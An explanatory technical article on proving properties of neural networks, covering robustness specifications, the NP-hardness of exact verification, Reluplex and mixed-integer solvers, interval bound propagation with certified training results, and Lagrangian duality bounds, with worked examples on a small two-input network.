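# Verifying neural networks with duality, cutting planes and interval bounds

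## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and why search for the largest violation?

Verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a given set, which is usually infinite. An engineer might want a proof that no slight change to the pixels of a photograph will change the label an image classifier gives it, or that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. Researchers call the property a specification and a program that looks for such a proof a verifier. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe how their group at the AI laboratory DeepMind turns the proof into a search for a maximum. The verifier looks for the largest amount by which any allowed input could break the specification,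 and tries to show that this amount is not above zero.

### From pixels to scores

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a matrix of weights W, a list of constants b (the biases) and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by W, adds b, and applies the activation function to the result, usually one number at a time. In verified networks the function is most often the ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With x_0 for the input and ℓ for the number of the layer, the computation runs

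z_ℓ = W_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ,  x_{ℓ+1} = ReLU(z_ℓ),  for ℓ = 0, 1, …, L − 1,

and x_L is the output. The last layer usually skips the ReLU. The numbers in z_ℓ are the pre-activations of that layer's neurons, and the numbers in x_{ℓ+1} are their activations. By the time anyone verifies the network, training has fixed every weight and bias, so the network is a known function, if perhaps one with millions of constants in it.

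For an image classifier, x_0 lists the pixel values and x_L holds one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Correctness is hard to specify for such a network. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Robustness is easier to specify. The definition starts from one image that the classifier labels correctly and a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to each pixel. The input set is every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original, and the specification is that the label stays the same across the whole set. The specification can be false even when ε is tiny. Kohli and colleagues show a picture that a classifier labels a sloth and a slightly altered copy that it labels a race car, with over 99% confidence both times, although no pixel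 differs by more than 0.0078. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

A much smaller network makes the ideas easier to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes

z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  a1 = ReLU(z1),  a2 = ReLU(z2),  y = a1 + a2.

At the input (0.2, −0.6), for instance, z1 is −0.4 and z2 is 0.8, so a1 = 0, a2 = 0.8 and y = 0.8. The specification is that y ≤ 2.5 for every input in the square.

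### Why trying inputs is not enough

Even if y never passes 2.5 on a million tested points, another point may still break the specification. With two inputs, a tester can cover the whole square by running the network on a fine grid and working out how much y can change between neighbouring grid points. This is impractical for images because they have too many inputs. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each can change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, there are up to 5^784 pictures to try, or about 10^548, even without allowing values between the steps.

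Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They explain that finding n failing inputs shows that at least n inputs fail, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound on the number that fail.

Instead of drawing points at random, testers can use an attack, which is an algorithm that searches for the worst input, often by following the slope of the scores uphill from the original image. Attacks find failures that random tests miss. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that matched human performance on average in a 3D navigation task, but a targeted search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. However, an attack may find nothing simply because it is weak. Kohli and colleagues also report that many models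 that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

### One number to maximise

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, write a specification as a linear inequality on the output:

cᵀx_L + d ≤ 0  for every x_0 in the input set S.

Here c holds one coefficient per output, cᵀx_L is the sum of the outputs multiplied by their coefficients, and d is a constant. To check that label j never overtakes an image's true label i, we set c_j = 1, c_i = −1, every other entry of c to zero, and d = 0. The left side is then the score of j minus the score of i, so j never gets ahead if the inequality holds. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such inequalities for each image, which the verifier can check one at a time. For the two-input network, c = 1 and d = −2.5.

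The left side is the violation: how far the output oversteps the specification, or, when negative, how much room it has left. The specification is true exactly when the largest violation over S is at most zero. Verification therefore becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise cᵀx_L + d, subject to x_0 ∈ S and to the layer equations above.

The formulation treats every z_ℓ and x_ℓ as an unknown and every layer equation as a constraint, even though the same quantity could be written as a function of x_0 alone. Keeping the equations as constraints lets a verifier loosen them, and all the bounds come from loosening them.

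Verification is a yes-or-no question, but we search for the largest violation because that number can be bounded from above and below. Running the network on any input in S gives a violation no larger than the maximum, so even a weak attack gives a valid lower bound. An upper bound comes from a relaxation, which is an easier problem that allows more points than the original. Every true computation of the network is still allowed, so the maximum of the relaxation cannot be smaller than the true one. Bounding each layer's values with intervals gives one relaxation, and replacing constraints with weighted penalties for breaking them (Lagrangian duality) gives another.

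Suppose an attack on the small network finds an input with y = 2, and a relaxation shows that y never exceeds 3. The relaxation proves the specification y ≤ 3.5, and the attack's input is a counterexample that refutes y ≤ 1.5. For y ≤ 2.5 the answer is "unknown" because the true maximum could be anywhere from 2 to 3. A better attack or a tighter relaxation might settle it.

Lower and upper bounds can also be computed for a whole test set. Dvijotham and colleagues used an attack to find a lower bound on the share of test images that a small perturbation can push to a wrong label. They computed an upper bound with their verifier, limited to 300 seconds per problem. On classifiers with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, the two bounds nearly met for perturbation radii up to two brightness steps. Any gap between the bounds is the share of images that remain undecided.

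Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if a property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not real. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, so a sound but incomplete verifier should be judged by how often it proves true properties. When such a verifier computes an upper bound on the violation that is above zero, this shows only that the relaxation contains a point that violates the property, and the network may never produce that point.

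### Other properties in the same form

The inequality also applies to networks that don't process images. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five possible manoeuvres, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Here c selects that score, and d is minus the threshold. Earlier certification of such systems had included 1.5 million simulations, but Katz and colleagues note that these cannot rule out faulty behaviour in the continuous space between the simulated encounters.

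Monotonicity can be written in the same form. For example, a lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Dvijotham and colleagues fix a starting input x_nom, let S contain the inputs that are at least as large in every coordinate, and require that the output at x_nom minus the output at x_0 is never positive for any x_0 in S. In the notation above, c = −1 and d is the output at x_nom. The small network fails this test because raising x2 from −1 to 0 at the input (0, −1) lowers y from 1 to 0, a violation of 1.

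This covers only one starting point, and full monotonicity requires covering all of them. Katz and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in proving that small input changes have small effects everywhere, not just around one chosen input. They combined two copies of the network into one larger network and put a linear constraint between the two inputs. The same method could be used to prove monotonicity, but it requires twice as many ReLUs and a far bigger input set, and they succeeded only on small networks.

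Limiting the number of inputs that can change alters S but not c or d. Suppose an attacker may change at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The set of allowed images is not convex. With k = 1, two images that each change a different pixel are allowed, but their average is not, because it changes both pixels. Dvijotham and colleagues can still use this set, because their method only requires that S is bounded and that a linear function is easy to maximise over it. If the function gives pixel i the weight w_i, changing that pixel increases the function by at most ε|w_i|, so the maximum is reached by changing the k pixels with the largest possible gains.

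A proof about one image's neighbourhood does not extend to the next image, and no algorithm removes this limit. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that nobody can list in advance every natural image around which the label should be constant. They add that the neighbourhoods in use are small and somewhat arbitrary. People choose them because everyone agrees that the label should not change inside them, but the true region of constant label is presumably larger and much less regular.

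### How hard the exact problem is

Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard: a method that always did it efficiently would also solve every problem in the large class NP efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that. The usual proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause at once. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, turn any such list, with n variables, into a network with a single hidden layer. Each input x_i lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the output is

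Σ_i [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j).

The first sum adds up the distance of each variable x_i from ½, which is at most ½ and reaches ½ only when x_i is 0 or 1. The second sum runs over the clauses, and s_j adds up the three entries of clause j, counting x_i for "X_i" and 1 − x_i for "not X_i". When every input is 0 or 1, a satisfied clause subtracts nothing and an unsatisfied clause subtracts 1. So the output can reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

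If no assignment satisfies every clause, the output is at most n/2 − 1. For any input, let r be the total distance its coordinates move when each is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded point breaks some clause, so that clause subtracts at least 1 − r at the original input. The first sum there is n/2 − r, so the output is at most (n/2 − r) − (1 − r) = n/2 − 1. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below n/2 − ½ would therefore decide 3-SAT.

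Katz and colleagues had published a proof of this kind in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found that the part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. They repaired the proof, and its conclusion still holds. They also show that the problem remains hard when the weights and biases take only three distinct values. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it remains hard with only one input number. The paper encodes a whole assignment in the base-4 digits of that number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and builds a network whose output over such inputs can reach zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

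A refutation is easy to check because it is a single input that violates the property, and anyone can run it through the network. But Bollig shows that proving no such input exists is coNP-complete, and nobody knows whether every true property of this kind has a short proof.

The difficulty sits entirely in the ReLUs. A network without them is linear, and linear programming (maximising a linear function under linear constraints) handles it in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange use the fact that the same holds once someone has fixed which ReLUs are on, passing their input through, and which are off, giving zero. With n ReLUs there are up to 2^n patterns to consider. The small network has two ReLUs and four patterns:

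| Signs | y becomes | Largest value in the square |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, which occurs at every point with x1 = 1. So the specification y ≤ 2.5 holds by a margin of 0.5, and the largest violation is −0.5.

### The exact solvers of 2017, and what DeepMind gave up

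Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has about 2 × 10^90 on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues built their solver, Reluplex, to avoid visiting most of them. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and allows temporary mismatches between them during the search. It repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after five repairs of the same pair have failed to resolve the mismatch.

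Reluplex worked far better than general-purpose tools. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, it solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and the logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Harder properties took longer. Reluplex proved the specification about distant, slower aircraft for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. For another property it found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output contradicted the lookup table the network was supposed to replace.

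Two other lines of exact work date from the same year. Rüdiger Ehlers combined case splitting with a linear relaxation of each ReLU, one that many later verifiers share. Other groups handed the problem to solvers for mixed-integer programs (MIPs), which are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange write out the usual encoding of a ReLU with pre-activation z and activation a. It adds a spare variable s and a switch t that must be 0 or 1:

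z = a − s,  a ≥ 0,  s ≥ 0,  a ≤ M⁺(1 − t),  s ≤ M⁻t.

When t = 0, s must be zero, so a equals z and the ReLU is on. When t = 1, a must be zero and the ReLU is off. M⁺ and M⁻ must be at least as large as z can get in the positive and negative directions, so even an exact solver needs valid limits on every neuron before it can start.

All these methods are complete in principle, but Dvijotham and colleagues saw the same two obstacles in them: they did not scale to large networks, and they depended on activation functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU. The method in the 2018 paper gives up completeness, but its bound works with any activation function and is valid whenever the user stops the computation. In the 2019 article, Kohli and colleagues present this method alongside using attacks to test networks and training networks to be robust. In their account of verification, duality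 makes the search for the largest violation tractable, and the extra constraints that result, called cutting planes, refine the bounding boxes that interval arithmetic puts around each layer. They describe the approach as "sound but incomplete".

Whether a loose upper bound is enough depends on how far the true maximum is below the property's limit. For the small network, an upper bound of 2.4 on y proves the property just as well as the exact maximum of 2, and we can find it without going through the sign patterns. An upper bound of 2.6 does not prove the property, even though the property is true.

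## How do interval bounds box in each layer, and why are the boxes loose?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to bound a network's output that takes the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time, and the limits for one layer form its bounding box. On the two-input network, IBP gives y ≤ 4, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. Its bounds are also too loose on most networks that weren't trained for it. IBP is still useful because it is fast enough to run during training, which can produce networks whose boxes are nearly exact.

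### The interval formulas

Suppose each input x_j of a linear layer lies between l_j and u_j. Neuron i computes z_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i. This sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit:

upper limit of z_i = b_i + Σ_{W_ij > 0} W_ij u_j + Σ_{W_ij < 0} W_ij l_j.

Swapping u_j and l_j gives the lower limit. Done literally, this takes four matrix multiplications per layer, because the positive and the negative part of W each multiply both sets of limits. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, get the same box with two. They describe each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, and compute

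μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

Activation functions are easier to bound because the common ones, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, never decrease as their input grows. Such a function h turns the interval [l, u] into [h(l), h(u)]. Computing the bounds for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

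In the two-input network, z1 = x1 + x2 is largest when both inputs are 1, and z2 = x1 − x2 is largest when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Both pre-activations therefore lie in [−2, 2], both activations in [0, 2], and y in [0, 4]. The upper bound on the violation is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is above zero, so the verifier must return "unknown" even though y never exceeds 2.

Shrinking the input set lowers the interval bound. If each input runs from −s to s, the interval bound on y is 4s and the true maximum is 2s. The interval bound therefore proves y ≤ 2.5 only for s up to 0.625, although the property holds for s up to 1.25.

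### What a box leaves out

The limits on the hidden neurons are all exact. The first pre-activation reaches 2 at the input (1, 1), and the second reaches 2 at (1, −1). The bound becomes loose when the last layer adds the two upper limits, because reaching both would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at once.

The pairs (a1, a2) that the network can produce fill the triangle a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0, a1 + a2 ≤ 2. The box is the square around that triangle and has twice its area. No smaller box contains the triangle, because the triangle touches all four sides. The box is loose because it limits each neuron separately and cannot express a relation between two of them, such as a1 + a2 ≤ 2.

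The verifier can avoid some of this loss at the last layer by combining the final linear layer with the specification before computing bounds, as Gowal and colleagues do. Suppose the small network had a second output, y′ = a1 − a2, and the specification were y′ ≤ y. Bounding the outputs separately gives y′ ≤ 2 and y ≥ 0, which allows y′ to exceed y by 2. Subtracting first gives y′ − y = −2·a2, which cannot be positive when a2 lies in [0, 2], so the specification holds. This method does not help with y ≤ 2.5, because that specification involves only one output and no terms cancel.

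### How the error grows with depth

In a deeper network, each layer starts from a box that is already too large and adds its own error. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one hidden layer in which a wrong label's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one, but interval bounds allow it to be up to 0.6 above.

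They work out the size of the error for networks without activation functions, where the exact answer is easy to compute. If every input has radius ε, the true radius of the outputs after L layers is

|W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1| ε,

and the radius from IBP is

|W_L| ⋯ |W_2| |W_1| ε.

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, before those contributions can cancel. In the small network without its ReLUs, x2 reaches y along two routes, with weights 1 and −1. These cancel, so y = 2·x1 has radius 2. IBP adds the absolute values of the two weights instead and gets a radius of 4.

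Interval bounds loosen quickly when the same layer is repeated. If each layer replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, and the inputs x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1, then two layers give 2·x1 and 2·x2. The true range therefore doubles every two layers, while the boxes double at every layer. After twenty layers the true range is ±1,024 and the interval bound is ±1,048,576. A ReLU network can behave in exactly the same way if its biases are large enough to keep every ReLU on.

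Real weights are less regular, but Mao and colleagues prove a similar result for linear networks of this kind with random starting weights. The ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius, which they call tightness, falls exponentially with depth and more slowly, following a power law, with width.

They also show that, with two linear layers, IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, the weight products along all the paths between them have the same sign. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some others, but it makes a network much less flexible than an ordinary one. If W_2W_1 is a d × d matrix and neither W_1 nor W_2 contains zeros, only 2d − 1 of the product's d² signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 of the 100 signs, and those 19 determine the rest.

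### Training against the interval bound

The bound is computed from the weights using multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, so a training algorithm can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect it. Kohli and colleagues point out that any such bound can be used in training if it is quick enough to compute. Training with a bound like this is called certified training. It differs from adversarial training, in which an attack searches for a bad input near each training image and the network learns from that input.

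Training lowers a loss, a number that is small when the network does well on an example. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. If s_i is the score of the true label, it equals

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(s_j − s_i)),

which is near zero when the true label is far ahead of all the others. Gowal and colleagues compute it twice for each image, once from the actual scores and once from the worst scores that the boxes allow, with the true label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. They minimise

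κ × (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst scores).

Suppose there are only two labels, and the true one leads by 3, but the boxes allow the other to lead by 1. The loss is about 0.05 for the actual outputs and about 1.31 for the worst case the boxes allow, so training changes the weights mostly to reduce the worst-case loss. It can do this by making the network more robust or the boxes tighter, and in practice it does both.

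Using this loss at full strength from the start does not work well, probably because the boxes are so large in an untrained network. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to start with ε = 0, where each box is a single point and the two losses are equal, and raise ε slowly to its target. They also start with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lower it to ½. Setting the target ε above the value used in testing often helped.

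The usual measure of success is verified accuracy, which many papers call certified accuracy. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues raised verified accuracy from 80.68% to 91.95% at ε = 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they raised it from 21.78% to 32.04% at ε = 8/255. At the smaller radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a method with tighter bounds by Eric Wong and colleagues did better.

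Speed was a large part of the appeal of interval bounds. For a small digit classifier, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong's method.

The verified accuracies above come from a computationally intensive mixed-integer solver, run after training. For the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, interval bounds alone give a verified accuracy of 31.56%, close to the 32.04% obtained with the solver. The gap is wider at 2/255, where intervals give 44.12% and the solver gives 50.02%. The looseness of the intervals therefore depends on the network's weights, and training can remove most of it.

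### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Surprisingly, tighter bounds mostly don't work better than loose ones in training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with intervals and with four relaxations that are usually tighter. hBox treats linear layers exactly and uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs, those whose pre-activation can be negative or positive. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. CROWN uses the same upper line but picks its lower line according to the neuron's limits. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on a network with ordinary training, and a higher number means the relaxation proved more.

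| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Free of jumps | Low sensitivity | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

The results were similar on three other image sets. One tighter relaxation beat intervals by 0.7 points in one case, but none beat them consistently.

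hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so for any network it can verify every image that intervals can. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for intervals. Training with hBox still produced a worse network, so the problem must be in the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons for this, shown in the third and fourth columns of the table.

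The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Take a single neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and one weight w to train. For w between −1 and 1 its true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1. CROWN's lower line under the ReLU is flat when w ≤ 0, which also gives 1. When w is positive, CROWN uses a sloping line instead, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and increases with w, so a training step that follows the slope raises w, although lowering w by 0.1 would bring the bound back to 1. Training can therefore cross such a jump and fail to return.

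The second reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in a fixed direction, and the interval bound is then piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use lines of slope u/(u − l), where the limits u and l both depend on the weights, so each ReLU layer adds new divisions and the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. Jovanović and colleagues' worst-case formula gives a degree of up to 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

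This explanation fits the table, but the table has only five relaxations, and they differ in other ways too. Jovanović and colleagues tested it more directly by widening plain intervals with a slack that followed a sawtooth between 0 and 2 as the limits changed. Verified accuracy was 78.3% with few teeth and 11.3% with a thousand times as many, although the average slack was about the same. A network that gives the same digit every time scores about 11%. But adding teeth also makes them steeper, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the jumps from that of the steep slopes between them.

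Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the tighter relaxations, but removing one flaw often introduced another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) keeps the relaxations unchanged and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. The averaged loss has no jumps, even where the original does. In one comparison, smoothing raised verified accuracy with DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, from 90.04% to 91.88%. Intervals reached 91.23% without smoothing and did slightly worse with it. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss was the obstacle, although the gain over intervals, a much simpler method, was only 0.65 points.

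### Current accuracies, and what they cost

Intervals have kept their place. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. What has changed is how much weight it gets. The method MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimises

(1 − α) × (loss on an input found by an attack) + α × (loss on the worst scores from IBP).

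The first loss usually underestimates the true worst-case loss and the second usually overestimates it, and α sets the balance between them. For small α, the mixture may fall below the true worst-case loss. The proof is still sound, because a verifier produces it after training and its soundness doesn't depend on how the weights were chosen.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, used six MTL-IBP networks as test problems in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists the networks' accuracies. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard-width network labels 83.54% of unaltered test images correctly and has a verified accuracy of 66.04%. At ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. The verifier ran out of time on some images, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

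Since 2018, verified accuracy has risen by 16 points at the smaller radius but by only 3.5 points at the larger one, 8/255. Much of the later progress there may have come from better tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several methods with an automatic search and found that plain IBP remains competitive at 8/255. It reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% verified accuracy, against 54.18% and 35.27% for a comparable MTL-IBP network. Restoring the gradual change of κ, which later papers had dropped, was important.

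Published accuracies in this field also tend to be too high because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method they tried.

Training networks to be verifiable lowers their ordinary accuracy. Classifiers with standard training have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, though usually with larger networks. The VNN-COMP networks fall more than 11 points short of that at 2/255 and about 38 points short at 8/255, where the network mislabels over two in five unaltered photographs. The loss was proportionally larger in the first attempt on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues got 51.16% of labels right with ordinary training and 15.96% with IBP at ε = 1/255. They could verify 6.13% of the images with the IBP network.

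Mao and colleagues trace part of this drawback to the sign condition. Training with IBP pushes the weights towards networks that intervals bound exactly, and those networks can represent fewer functions. When they measured tightness after training, plain IBP had raised it almost to the maximum, while newer methods that use intervals more sparingly had raised it less and performed better. Adversarial training barely changed tightness, and gave higher ordinary accuracy but less robustness.

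A network trained with less emphasis on interval bounds needs a better verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete verification and 63.24% with a complete verifier. Both figures are for the same network, so the difference of about 12 points comes entirely from tighter bounds and case splits.

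## How does duality give a bound that is always valid?

Lagrangian duality tightens the interval bound by replacing each of the network's equations with a penalty for breaking it, weighted by a multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound on the largest violation of the property being verified, so a verifier can adjust them step by step and stop at any time. On the two-input network, the best multipliers lower the bound on y from 4 to 3. The true maximum is 2, so this halves the gap but does not prove y ≤ 2.5.

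The method comes from the 2018 paper by Dvijotham and colleagues, which won the best paper award at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) summarises it and adds some results on training.

### Prices on broken equations

The interval bound of 4 on the small network comes from setting z1 = z2 = 2, which no input produces. Duality still allows such impossible combinations but charges for them. The last layer only adds the two activations, so we can maximise ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) directly. With penalties, the expression becomes

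ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + μ1(z1 − x1 − x2) + μ2(z2 − x1 + x2).

Here μ1 and μ2 are the multipliers. The inputs x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1] and the pre-activations z1 and z2 over [−2, 2], and all four vary independently. Each bracket is the error in one equation, which is zero when the pre-activation equals the value computed from the inputs.

If both multipliers are −¼, the penalties add up to −¼(z1 + z2 − 2·x1). When z1 = z2 = 2, the bracket is at least 2, so the penalties subtract at least ½, and the maximum of the whole expression falls from 4 to 3.5.

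A deeper network has two kinds of equation to price. The multipliers μ_ℓ go with the linear equations z_ℓ = W_ℓx_ℓ + b_ℓ, and λ_ℓ with the activation equations x_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ(z_ℓ), where h_ℓ is the activation function of layer ℓ. Each is a list with one number per neuron. The penalised expression, known as the Lagrangian, is

cᵀh_{L−1}(z_{L−1}) + d + Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L−1} μ_ℓᵀ(z_ℓ − W_ℓx_ℓ − b_ℓ) + Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L−2} λ_ℓᵀ(x_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ(z_ℓ)).

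This expression uses h_{L−1}(z_{L−1}) in place of the output x_L, so the last activation equation needs no multiplier. The verifier maximises the expression over x_0 in the input set S and every other x_ℓ and z_ℓ in its bounding box. The maximum depends only on the multipliers, and we call it the dual function, g(μ, λ).

The proof that g(μ, λ) is an upper bound takes two lines:

1. In a true computation of the network every bracket is zero, so the Lagrangian equals the violation cᵀx_L + d.
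2. Every true computation lies inside the boxes, so the maximum g(μ, λ) is at least as large as the violation of any of them.

This property is weak duality. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe state it for minimisation, where it gives lower bounds, and stress that it also holds for nonconvex problems. The proof doesn't use the shape of the activation functions. It allows multipliers of either sign because the constraints are equations. The multiplier of an inequality must have a fixed sign, or the penalty could lower the value of a point that satisfies the inequality.

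The network's equations already keep every neuron within its box, but once penalties replace the equations, the boxes are needed to keep the bound finite. Without limits on z1, ReLU(z1) + μ1z1 grows forever as z1 rises if μ1 is above −1, and as z1 falls if μ1 is below 0. Every value of μ1 meets at least one of these conditions, so the bound would always be infinite.

### One neuron at a time

A large network has a great many variables to maximise over, but the Lagrangian separates them. The equations were what tied the layers together, and in the penalties each variable appears in its own terms. Collecting those terms gives

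- for the input: −(W_0ᵀμ_0)ᵀx_0, with x_0 in S;
- for the activations of each hidden layer: (λ_{ℓ−1} − W_ℓᵀμ_ℓ)ᵀx_ℓ, with x_ℓ in its box;
- for the pre-activations of each layer: μ_ℓᵀz_ℓ − λ_ℓᵀh_ℓ(z_ℓ), with z_ℓ in its box and λ_{L−1} = −c;
- a constant: d − Σ_ℓ b_ℓᵀμ_ℓ.

The dual function is the sum of the separate maxima and the constant.

The hidden activations are the easiest part because each has a single coefficient, whose sign determines whether the activation is set to its upper or lower limit, as in interval arithmetic.

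The same rule handles an input that can vary by up to ε in each coordinate. If S instead contains every input within straight-line distance ε of a given point, the maximum is the value at that point plus ε times the length of the coefficient vector. S can also be discrete. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of an input that marks edges of a graph, where the marked edges must connect all the nodes without forming a loop. A standard maximum spanning tree algorithm finds the input that gives the maximum.

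For a pre-activation, the problem is to maximise μz − λh(z) for a single number z between its limits l and u. With a ReLU, this function is a straight line below zero and another straight line above it. Its maximum must therefore be at l, at u or at the corner between the lines:

max(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u) when l < 0 < u.

If the interval does not contain zero, there is no corner and only the two ends need checking.

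The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is curved, so the maximum may also be at a point inside the interval where the slope is zero. The slope of μz − λσ(z) is μ − λσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and setting it to zero gives

σ(z) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2, and then z = ln(σ(z)/(1 − σ(z))).

Solutions exist only if μ/λ is above 0 and at most ¼. The verifier compares the function's values at l, at u and at any solution between them. For μ = 3/16 and λ = 1 on the interval [−2, 2], the solutions are z ≈ −1.10 and z ≈ 1.10, where σ(z) is ¼ and ¾. The function is about −0.494 at the lower end and −0.506 at the upper end, but it is higher, about −0.456, at z ≈ −1.10, so checking only the ends would give an invalid bound.

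The hyperbolic tangent works the same way, with tanh(z) = ±√(1 − μ/λ) at the points of zero slope. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, doesn't split into separate neurons. Dvijotham and colleagues treat each of its inputs in turn as the largest. The others then have simple best values, which leaves a function of one variable.

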